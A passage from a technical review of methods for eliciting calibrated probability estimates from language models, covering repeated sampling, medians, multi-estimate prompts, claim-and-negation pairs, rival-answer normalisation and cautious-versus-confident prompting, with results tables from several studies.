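Averaging a favourable and a critical answer cancels the opposite effects of the two prompts and some of the random variation between answers. Averaging two answers to a neutral prompt would also reduce the random variation. A fair test of opposed framings therefore compares their average with the average of the same number of answers to one neutral prompt.

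Suppose the random noise in an answer has variance v, whichever prompt produced it. For a given patch, answers to the neutral prompt are off by c₀ on average, and the midpoint between the two opposed prompts' typical answers is off by c. The expected squared errors are then

two answers to the neutral prompt, averaged: c₀² + v/2

one answer to each opposed prompt, averaged: c² + v/2

The noise term is the same for both methods, so averaging over opposed framings does better only if the midpoint of the framed answers is closer to the truth than the neutral prompt's typical answer. This requires either that the framing that pushes toward the truth shifts the answer more than the other does, or that the framings bring in something the neutral prompt misses.

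### Why one prompt produces different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software running it picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different final estimate. A model reviewing a patch might start with the passing tests and put the probability that the patch is correct at 85%, or start with a missing check for an empty list and put it at 65%.

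Models differ in how much their answers vary when a question is repeated. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked three models the same everyday probability questions twice. The two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B, both small open models, but only 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging the two answers would lower the Brier score by a quarter of the squared gap, or about 0.0023, 0.0015 and 0.0001 respectively. Averaging repeated answers would therefore give almost no benefit for a model as consistent as GPT-6.1 Sol.

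Each of these answers came from a separate call, a new conversation with no memory of the others. A person's second guess suffers when they still remember the first and tends to improve if weeks go by, but a model starts from the same prompt and the same learned knowledge every time. Waiting three weeks between calls therefore makes them no more different than waiting a second, unless the company has changed the model in between. The noise in separate calls is independent, but every answer contains the error c₀.

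If the programmer instead asks for five estimates in one response, the model writes each one with the earlier ones already in its context. It can repeat its first number or space the rest evenly around it, so the five estimates may contain little more information than one.

### What repetition gains on forecasting questions

In the forecasting system that Alur and colleagues built, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. That gain equals the mean squared distance of the runs from their average, so a typical run was about 6.5 percentage points from the average. The expected gain from averaging n answers is proportional to 1 − 1/n. The scores in the table are estimated from this relationship, except those for one and ten runs, which were measured.

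| Runs averaged | Brier score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1159 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1145 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1140 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 0.1135 | 100% |

A larger test by Alur and colleagues, on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, fits this pattern. The Brier score fell sharply when they averaged five forecasts instead of one, and only a little more when they averaged 15.

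Averaging two runs gives half the improvement that repetition can achieve. On these questions, the average of answers to two opposed prompts would have to score below about 0.1159 to show that the framing helped. A researcher who compared that average with a single answer could credit the framing with an improvement that came from asking twice.

Some of that system's gain may have come from its separate web searches, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found a similar gain without searching. They trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast news events and asked each of 965 questions five times, with the same news summaries in the prompt each time. For the version trained to minimise the Brier score, single answers scored 0.1648 on average and the median of the five scored 0.1610.

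It is less clear that calibration improved. ECE was 0.0650 with one answer per question and 0.0602 with the median of five, but a difference of about half a percentage point is too small to mean much here. ECE was lower still, at 0.0568, when the researchers scored all five answers separately.

In the same paper, Turtel and colleagues found that the choice of training reward affected how noisy the forecasts were. They suggest that a noisy model with little bias may suit someone who can average several forecasts, while a consistent model may suit someone who acts on a single forecast.

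Instead of averaging the answers, the programmer could show them all to a model and ask it to choose the best. Alur and colleagues tried this with ten forecasts, and the chosen forecast scored 0.1191, barely better than the 0.1199 that a single forecast scored in the same comparison. A model that could write its own combined forecast scored 0.1168, still worse than the plain average. The only method that beat the average scored 0.1125. It had a model identify where the ten forecasts disagreed, search the web to settle those points, and replace the average only when it was highly confident in the change. The advantage probably came from the new facts, since models that only reread the existing forecasts did worse than averaging.

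### Taking the median of repeated guesses

The most direct test of the inner crowd on language models uses quantities instead of probabilities. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, wrote three sets of questions:

- 15 about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a container, such as a measuring cup.
- 15 about figures for a later period than the models' training data covered, such as Tesla's revenue in early 2024.
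- 51 about Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state and Washington, D.C., in the 2024 election.

The study asked ten models each question 30 times at temperature 1 and took the median of each model's answers. For comparison, it also took the most common answer, the mean, and a single answer at temperature 0. For two of the models, the table gives the average error as a proportion of the true value, so 0.49 means that the answers were off by 49% on average.

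| Questions | Model | Median of 30 | Most common of 30 | Mean of 30 | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| Containers | GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Later figures | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Later figures | GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Election | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Election | GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

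Across the models, the median was reliably more accurate than both the single answer and the most common answer on all three sets. It also needed fewer samples. On the later figures and the election, the median of five answers was more accurate than the most common of 30 answers.

Majority voting works poorly for quantities because a model may never give the same number twice. When asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384. The median was 81 and the correct answer was 62. Voting can also select a refusal. Mistral 7B's most common answer for Tesla's revenue was 0, which it gave in nine of 30 attempts with the explanation that it couldn't predict the future.

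These examples also show that much of the large gain came from discarding absurd answers. GPT-4, which gave fewer of them, gained almost nothing over its single answer. A stated probability can't be off by a factor of a thousand, so there is much less to gain by discarding the extremes. On the election questions, where the answers are percentages, the mean was at least as accurate as the median for eight of the ten models. In the forecasting system from Alur and colleagues, the median of the ten runs scored almost the same as the mean (0.1138 and 0.1140). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined five separate trials per question and found that averaging on the log-odds scale had no consistent advantage over averaging the probabilities themselves.

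Repeating the election questions also left a clear error in place. Chuang and colleagues converted the state forecasts of one model, Llama 2 7B, into electoral votes. The medians gave Donald Trump 194 votes, but he won 312. They were closer than the single answers (176) or the most common answers (148), but still biased towards the Democrats. On the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

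### Repeated answers or several models

With a fixed budget, the programmer could also ask different models the question. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking one model repeatedly. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B) estimated the weights of 100 people, the weights of 100 small objects and the prices of 100 products from photographs.

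For people and objects, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures, for a total of 75 answers per photograph. Combining these answers lowered a single model's error only marginally compared with one answer at temperature 0. Taking the median across all three models gave the largest improvement. The median of all 225 answers was not significantly better than the median of three answers, one from each model at temperature 0. On average, the three-model median was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses, compared with 50% for a typical guess.

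This is probably because the models had different biases. In one example, Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini underestimated a person's weight while Llama overestimated it, so the median was closer to the true weight than any one model's typical answer. Opposed framings are meant to make errors cancel in this way within a single model, although even different models share many errors.

Talebirad and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Chuang and colleagues, who found large gains from repeating questions to one model. The prompts may explain the difference. Chuang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, while Talebirad and colleagues told them to output only a number and limited each reply to ten tokens. A model that reasons at length has many more points at which a random choice can lead to a different answer. Neither paper tested this explanation. Letting the model reason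 first would probably make averaging repeated answers more useful, and it may also improve each answer.

### Several estimates in one response

Asking for several estimates at once takes only one call. Jhang's two studies used a prompt that asks for five probabilities and a weight for how likely each one is, then calculated the weighted average. In one example, the prompt describes Tomasz, a keen hiker and birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it listed 2% again, along with two lower estimates (0.5% and 1%) and two higher ones (3% and 5%). It gave the largest weights to 1% and 2%, and the weighted average was 1.925%.

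The format does make extreme answers rarer. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang found that the share of answers at 5% or less or 95% or more fell in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 30% to 4%. Averaging five different numbers is bound to make extreme answers less common. The questions had no known true probabilities, so the drop doesn't show whether the more moderate answers were better calibrated.

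In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) went on to test whether the five-estimate format reduces known biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. The study preregistered 45 tests across five configurations, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. After corrections for multiple tests and missing answers, 11 still showed an effect in a definite direction. At least six of those compared direct single answers with each other, so they don't measure the effect of the five-estimate format.

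Only one of the 45 effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had decided in advance would matter (5 points for that test), and it was harmful. The prompt told the model that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100%. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b was 10.7 points further from 100% than with one. Averaging itself could be the cause, because no estimate can exceed 100% and any spread among the five therefore pulls their average down. But the same change of format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

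A follow-up tested four other models on problems with exact answers. In some, the model had to work out an updated probability from how common something was and how reliable the evidence for it was. Others came in pairs that described the same facts positively and negatively. In an invented example, 60% of cases belong to group A, where 50% succeed, and 40% belong to group B, where 40% succeed, so the overall success rate is 46%. The negative version gives the failure rates instead, 50% for group A and 60% for group B, but the model must still find the chance of success.

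The table shows the results in percentage points. The last row is the gap between the answers to the positive and negative versions.

| | One direct answer | Arithmetic worked out first | Several estimates | Several estimates with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on updating problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on paired descriptions | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between the descriptions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

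Asking for weights increased all three figures, by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. When Jhang took a plain average of the same responses, ignoring the weights, each figure changed by less than 0.1 points. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates the models gave.

Weights sometimes matter more. In preliminary runs of the main study, weighting the same five estimates reduced the error on updating problems for all six configurations. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the error fell from 5.9 points to 0.9. A plausible explanation is that the model gave the correct answer a high weight and filled the remaining places with numbers it considered unlikely.

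On the paired descriptions, asking for weighted estimates instead of one answer reduced the average error from 7.9 points to 2.1, but only because the error of one model, Gemma 4 26B, fell by 31.5 points. For the other three models, the error rose by an average of 2.8 points. In another variation, the model gives one estimate first and then five in ascending order. This roughly halved the gap between descriptions for GPT-4o-mini in an exploratory test. When Jhang tested those two changes in a preregistered experiment on four models, neither had a reliable overall effect.

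The follow-up also compared one response with separate calls on a different task. The models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true, and Jhang rescaled the three numbers to add up to 100%. The average error was 7.4 points when the models gave all three probabilities in one response and 7.0 when they gave each in a separate call, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

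These experiments all test a response format. None tests opposed framings by averaging the answers to a positive and a negative description, but the published figures limit how much such averaging could have helped. For any pair of answers, the mean absolute error equals the framing error or the shared error, whichever is larger. For direct answers, the framing error averaged about 4.6 points (half the gap of 9.2), and the mean absolute error was 7.9. The shared error must therefore have averaged between about 3.3 and 7.9 points, and averaging the answers to the two descriptions would have removed none of it. Answers given after working out the arithmetic had no error.

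## Asking about a claim and its negation

Adding "not" to a claim is the smallest change that produces an opposed framing. A programmer can ask a model how likely it is that a patch fixes the bug and, in a separate conversation, how likely it is that the patch does not fix it. The two answers, p and q, should sum to 100%. If they don't, at least one is wrong, and the programmer can tell this without knowing whether the patch works. Turning an inconsistent pair into one probability is harder, because there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

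### Three ways to combine the two answers

Suppose the model gives 90% for "fixes" and 60% for "does not fix". The 60% implies a 40% chance that the patch works. Here are three ways to combine the answers:

- The mean of p and 1−q is (0.90 + 0.40)/2, or 65%.
- The ratio p/(p+q) is 0.90/1.50, or 60%.
- The log-odds mean, which converts 90% and 40% to log-odds before averaging, is 71%.

The mean, the ratio and the log-odds mean all cancel a tendency to say "yes", but each assumes that the tendency works differently. If a model gives 90% to a claim and 60% to its negation, the mean is right if the tendency added the same number of points to both answers, raising 65% and 35% by 25 points each. The ratio is right if the tendency multiplied both answers by the same factor, in this case 60% and 40% by 1.5. The log-odds mean is right if the tendency added the same amount to both log-odds, in this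 case 1.3 to the log-odds of 71% and 29%.

The pair of answers fits all three assumptions equally well, so the programmer would need past outcomes to know which method suits the model. But only the log-odds assumption can hold for all probabilities, because adding 25 points to 80% gives 105%, and multiplying 80% by 1.5 gives 120%.

| Answers for the claim and its negation | Mean | Ratio | Log-odds mean |
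|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 65% | 60% | 71% |
| 40% and 10% | 65% | 80% | 71% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A model that leans towards "no" might answer 40% for the claim and 10% for its negation. The mean and the log-odds mean are the same as for 90% and 60%, but the ratio rises to 80%. The ratio's distance from 50% is the mean's distance divided by p + q. The ratio is therefore closer to 50% than the mean when the model leans towards "yes" (p + q is above 1) and further from 50% when it leans towards "no" (p + q is below 1).

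If a model gives a patch a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of failing, but only 70% of such patches work, the first answer is 20 points too high and the second is 20 points too low. None of the three methods corrects this error. They all return 90%, because the two answers sum to 100%. The framing error, (p+q−1)/2, is zero here, so the plain mean has the same Brier score as picking one answer at random. For answers of 90% and 60%, the plain mean lowers the Brier score relative to a random pick by the square of the framing error, or 0.0625.

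### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported the same bias in 12 language models that forecast the answers to 31 yes-or-no questions. Later studies found biases toward both agreement and disagreement.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question several ways. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, that the clause was valid. In English, switching from the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("void" in this example) by 31% to 203%. Braun concludes that the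 models tend to answer "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern.

The published counts suggest a different conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid", but Braun compares the number of these answers with how often the model chose "void" in the neutral version. The table compares matching answers instead, for the 3,394 English questions. The middle columns show how often each model's answer amounted to the first option, and the last column adds the shares of "yes" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" questions, which should total 100%.

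| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | 98% |

On this comparison, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. But all five chose the first option less often in both yes-or-no versions than in the neutral version. Averaging the "agree" and "disagree" answers would remove the lean towards "yes" but not this drop. The problem is clearest for GPT-4o, whose yes-or-no figures of 42% and 43% are both about 20 points below its neutral figure. The neutral version may be the biased one, since it always listed that option first. Either way, the close match between GPT-4o's two yes-or-no figures doesn't show that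 they are right.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found that models differ in which answer they favour. They gave 29 models 14,320 short logic questions. For example, a prompt might state that someone will probably be at a party, then ask whether they might be there, in a question beginning "Is it true that". Another version begins "Is it false that", which reverses the correct answer. They measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" is correct and questions where "no" is correct, and used the lower figure as its score, so a model that always says "yes" would score zero. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance. Most favoured one answer whatever the logic required, and some leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no".

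Averaging would remove a bias toward saying "yes", but it may leave little information about which claims are true. A model that says "yes" to every claim and every negation ends up at 50% for every claim.

The wording of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between negated and plain versions of the same question. They also compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", and many people would hear the second as an invitation to say "yes". A programmer can avoid this reading by putting the "not" in the claim, as in "How likely is it that this patch does not fix the bug?"

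These studies recorded yes-or-no answers, but *Beyond Calibration* measured probabilities for 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The last column of the table, calculated from the average distances, shows the minimum improvement in Brier score from using the plain mean instead of picking one of the two answers at random.

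| | Average distance of the sum from 100% | Average sum | Minimum gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 105% | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 12.2 points | 105% | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 29.3 points | 74% | 0.021 |

Jev's inconsistency was small, but about five times what random variation between its answers would produce. Qwen's token probabilities were no more consistent when the model was confident. Step-by-step reasoning might have helped Qwen account for the "not", but the researchers had turned it off. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also found poor consistency under negation across several model families, with each of three methods for adjusting the token probabilities.

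GPT-5 may be much more consistent. *Beyond Calibration* cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to almost exactly 100%. Averaging the two answers from such a model would barely change its estimates.

### Gain and loss wording

Negation can also appear in the facts a user supplies. "This treatment has an 80% chance of success" and "this treatment has a 20% chance of not succeeding" contain the same information, but Zhang, Cui and colleagues found in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) that the two statements can lead to different advice. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with four different chances of success. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to recommend for or against an action or answer "uncertain".

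The recommendation changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. The models also rated the action as riskier under the loss wording, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%.

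Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same wording changed the recommendation 7.1% of the time, while switching between the two wordings changed it 34.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies in that follow-up. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them reduced changes between wordings from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt, as in "80% chance of success and 20% chance of not succeeding", reduced them to 6.7%, about the level of random variation. It also removed the average difference in the risk ratings.

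Restating both probabilities takes one call instead of two and works for recommendations, which can't be averaged as easily as numbers. A programmer could likewise write that a patch passes 80 tests and fails 20. But most of the scenarios had no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the more consistent advice was better. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice.

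### Averaging forecasts for a claim and its negation

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether making forecasts consistent also makes them more accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They treat a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices are 90% for "fixes" and 60% for "does not fix", a trader can place bets that profit whether or not the patch works. They measure the inconsistency by the largest profit the trader can guarantee, known as the arbitrage.

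The trader moves the price of the claim from p to x and the price of the negation from q to 1−x. In the kind of market that Paleka and colleagues use, moving the price of something from a to b earns ln(b/a) if it turns out true and ln((1−b)/(1−a)) if it turns out false. The trader's total profit is therefore

if the claim is true: ln(x/p) + ln(x/(1−q))

if the claim is false: ln((1−x)/(1−p)) + ln((1−x)/q)

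Raising x increases the profit if the claim is true and reduces it if the claim is false. The guaranteed profit is the smaller of the two, so it is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

ln(x/(1−x)) = ½ [ln(p/(1−p)) + ln((1−q)/q)]

The right-hand side is the mean of the log-odds of p and 1−q. For answers of 90% and 60%, x is 71% and the trader earns 0.34 whether the claim is true or false. The logarithms come from the market's payment rule. If the market paid by the Brier score instead, the same steps would give the plain mean of p and 1−q. The arbitrage argument therefore doesn't show that either average is closer to the truth.

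Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01, roughly the profit from answers of 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this test on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs based on news articles. It failed about as often when the second question was a paraphrase instead of a negation (56% and 53%), so much of the inconsistency probably came from ordinary variation between answers or wordings rather than from the negation.

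The researchers then built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini for the probability of an event and of its negation and returns the mean in log-odds. They also built one that combines the forecasts for the original question and a paraphrase. In further rounds, they applied the same procedure to the combined forecasts. The table shows the results on the news questions.

| Forecast | Inconsistent under negation | Brier score |
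|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 43% | 0.185 |
| Combined with its negation | 33% | 0.204 |
| Combined with negations, four rounds | 9% | 0.201 |
| Combined with a paraphrase | 49% | 0.176 |
| Combined with paraphrases, four rounds | 44% | 0.175 |

Combining forecasts for claims with forecasts for their negations made them much more consistent but less accurate. Paleka and colleagues call these runs preliminary and conclude only that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve accuracy. Using the negation did worse than using a simple rewording, though both methods use two answers in the first round.

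The likely reason is that the model forecast poorly when the question was negated. With a plain mean, the answers to the negated questions would need a Brier score of at least 0.223 for averaging to raise the score from 0.185 to 0.204. This figure is approximate because the researchers used the log-odds mean, but the answers to the negated questions were probably much less accurate than the answers to the originals. GPT-4o mini may have misread some of the negated questions, or some may not have been exact negations.

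Models in the study that were more consistent across all ten logical rules tested also tended to forecast better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 between violations and Brier scores. Violations of the negation rule alone predicted accuracy less reliably. Larger violations went with worse Brier scores on the prediction-market questions (a correlation of 0.60) but better ones on the news questions (−0.36). Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass the test by answering 50% to everything.

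GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer models may handle negated questions better. *Beyond Calibration* tested models from 2026, but its consistency checks don't use the correct answers, so they can't show whether averaging would have improved accuracy.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Wang and Stengel-Eskin obtained better results by asking about rival answers instead of a negation. They observe that a model may accept almost any claim about a subject it knows little about. For example, GPT-4.1 said that Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia for two years. In separate calls, it then gave 100% confidence to that answer and to seven others, including the correct answer of three.

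Their method is Distractor-Normalized Coherence, or DiNCo. The model answers a question and generates several plausible alternatives, then judges each one in a separate call. DiNCo divides the confidence in the original answer by the total confidence in all the answers. In the Tunisian example the total is 956%, so confidence in "two years" falls from 100% to about 10%. If the total is below 100%, DiNCo leaves the confidence unchanged, because the model may have failed to list the correct answer.

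The separate calls matter because a model that sees all the answers together can make its probabilities sum to 100% by arithmetic. The answers also have to conflict with each other. Including both "three years" and "3 years" would count the same possibility twice, so a small language model checks which answers mean the same thing and which contradict the original. Without this check, ECE for the divided confidences rose from 0.171 to 0.358.

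The full method then averages the divided confidence with the share of repeated samples that agree with the answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| Sample agreement | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| Confidence divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
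| Mean of divided confidence and sample agreement | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |

Dividing by a total above 100% always lowers confidence, which improves the calibration of almost any overconfident model. But AUROC rose too, so the method did more than lower confidence in every answer by a similar amount. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, so dividing by it tended to lower confidence more on those questions.

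Adding sample agreement helps because producing an answer and judging one can give different results. The answer that the model was most likely to produce matched the one it rated highest on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. Agreement among 100 samples alone was less well calibrated than the full method, which used five samples and five rival answers.

Dividing by the total can also worsen calibration. For the larger Qwen3-32B, it raised ECE from 0.153 to 0.194 and the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.169, although AUROC improved slightly. That model was already less overconfident, so the correction may have made it underconfident. Adding sample agreement lowered ECE to 0.065.

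The method is also weaker without access to token probabilities. Using only GPT-4.1's written replies on a harder set of factual questions, DiNCo had a better ECE than sample agreement alone (0.161 versus 0.220) but a worse AUROC (0.605 versus 0.750). Its Brier score of 0.251 was no better than always giving a confidence of 50%.

### Why rivals can help when negations do not

The results for DiNCo and for negated forecasts don't conflict, because the models were making different kinds of error. On trivia questions, the main problem was that the model accepted too many answers, and dividing by the total confidence corrects for that. When forecasting the news, a model may have too little information about the future. That affects its answers to both the claim and the negation, so averaging them leaves the error in place.

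Rival answers also provide more information than a negation. If a model is equally confident in "two years", "three years" and "four years", it doesn't know the answer. Yet the same model might give "two years" a 90% chance and "not two years" a 10% chance, and that pair would look consistent. Rivals also avoid the word "not", so the method doesn't depend on how well the model handles negated questions. Neither paper compared rivals and negations on the same questions, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

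*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses another method that avoids negating the claim. It measures how likely a model is to produce the claim's exact words after a prompt asking for a factual statement, and again after one asking for a non-factual statement. The difference between the two log-likelihoods, averaged over the claim's tokens, gives the log-odds that the claim is true, assuming true and false claims are equally common.

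Subtracting the log-likelihoods removes errors that they share, whereas averaging two probabilities for a claim would keep them. For instance, an unusual name makes a sentence less likely under both prompts, and the subtraction cancels this effect. Suppose the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ. Their difference then has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1−ρ)). A change of 1 in log-odds moves a probability by at most 25 points, so the root-mean-square calibration error is at most

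σ√(1−ρ) / (2√2)

If σ is 1, this limit is 0.35 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. The subtraction doesn't cancel misconceptions, because a false claim that the model has learned is more likely after the "factual" prompt in particular.

Srey and colleagues tested the method on about 48,700 true and false statements in eight languages. They compared it with asking the model directly whether each statement was true. The table gives the averages across languages.

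| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.339 | 0.379 | 0.591 |
| Probability of "True" divided by that of "True" or "False" | 0.206 | 0.269 | 0.694 |
| Difference between factual and non-factual prompts | 0.115 | 0.241 | 0.689 |

The difference between the prompts gave better calibration than the divided probability of "True", with almost the same discrimination. But its Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, which suggests that most of its probabilities were close to 50%. In English, ECE was 0.158 and AUROC was 0.778. In Hindi, ECE was much better at 0.060, but AUROC was only 0.581, so the probabilities were of little use for distinguishing true statements from false ones.

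## Opposite instructions: cautious or confident, verifier or critic

Negating a claim changes what the model has to judge, and some models handle the negated version badly. A programmer can avoid this by keeping the question the same and changing the instructions, for example by urging caution and then confidence, or by asking the model to confirm an answer and then to look for bugs. Researchers have tried both pairs of instructions. The main experiments don't report the plain average of the answers under two opposite instructions, but some of their published figures show roughly what that average would have done.

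### Five levels of caution

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model with five prompts. In the neutral prompt, they ask for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In the cautious prompt, they add that the decision is important and that the model should avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. In the confident prompt, they instead warn it against giving a right answer with low confidence. In the "very cautious" and "very confident" prompts, they tell the model to give low or high confidence, respectively, on almost all of its answers.

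The method then turns the five replies into one score:

score = mean confidence × answer consistency × confidence consistency

Answer consistency is the share of the replies that give the most common answer. Confidence consistency is 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences. It is 1 when all five are equal and falls as they spread out.

Suppose the five prompts produce confidences of 50%, 85%, 90%, 90% and 95%, and four of the five answers agree. The mean confidence is 82%, answer consistency is 0.8 and confidence consistency is 0.83, so the score is 55%.

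Neither consistency factor can be above 1, so the score can never exceed the mean. As with DiNCo, lower confidence alone can improve an overconfident model's calibration, so an improvement over a single answer is not evidence that averaging helped. Each of the five confidences also refers to whatever answer its prompt produced, so the mean can combine probabilities for different claims, as in the example, where one of the five belongs to a different answer.

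### How much the averaging contributes

Zhou and colleagues report how far each prompt moved GPT-3.5's average confidence from its level under the neutral prompt when the model answered without reasoning first. The table gives these changes in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the same change for the plain mean of all five prompts.

| Questions | Very cautious | Cautious | Confident | Very confident | Mean of all five |
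|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | −14.7 | −0.8 | −0.5 | +1.7 | −2.9 |
| Business ethics | −20.5 | 0.0 | −1.8 | +2.1 | −4.1 |
| Law | −17.7 | −1.6 | −1.3 | +3.3 | −3.5 |
| Counting objects | −16.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −3.4 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | −16.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.4 | −3.5 |
| Dates | −25.3 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| School maths | −26.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 | +5.4 | −4.6 |

These framings are worded as opposites, but they hardly had opposite effects. The very cautious prompt lowered confidence by 15 to 26 points, while the very confident prompt never raised it by more than about 5 points. The "confident" prompt slightly lowered it on every set of questions. Confidence probably rose so little because it was already close to 100%.

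The plain mean was only about 4 points below the neutral prompt on average, yet the full method cut this model's ECE by 21 points, from 0.418 to 0.207. If the model was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, averaging can explain only about 4 of those 21 points, and most of the rest must have come from the two consistency factors.

The very cautious prompt may have been more useful alone than in an average. When GPT-3.5 counted objects under the neutral prompt, it gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. Under the very cautious prompt, the answers it rated at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those it rated at 10% were right about 10% of the time. So the cautious prompt helped separate right answers from wrong ones instead of just lowering every confidence rating.

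Averaging would hide much of that separation. If the very cautious prompt gives 10% and the other four all give 100%, the mean is 82%. The confidence consistency factor partly corrects this by counting a large gap between framings as a sign of doubt, which lowers the 82% to 57%. A plain average doesn't account for the gap, so answers of 100% and 64% have the same mean as two answers of 82%.

### Comparison with five repeats

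Zhou and colleagues also compared their method with using the same prompt five times. The table shows averages over five question sets for GPT-3.5, this time with step-by-step reasoning.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Five repeats of one prompt | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Five prompts with different levels of caution | 0.117 | 0.754 |

The last two rows use the same number of calls but different formulas. The score for the repeats is the share of answers that agree. SteerConf multiplies its own share by two more numbers that can't exceed 1, which lowers the score further. The lower ECE could come from the varied prompts, the formula or both, and applying one formula to both sets of answers would show which. The difference in AUROC, which a uniform reduction in confidence can't produce, is small. The repeats had the higher AUROC on school maths (0.927 against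 0.856) and law (0.656 against 0.615).

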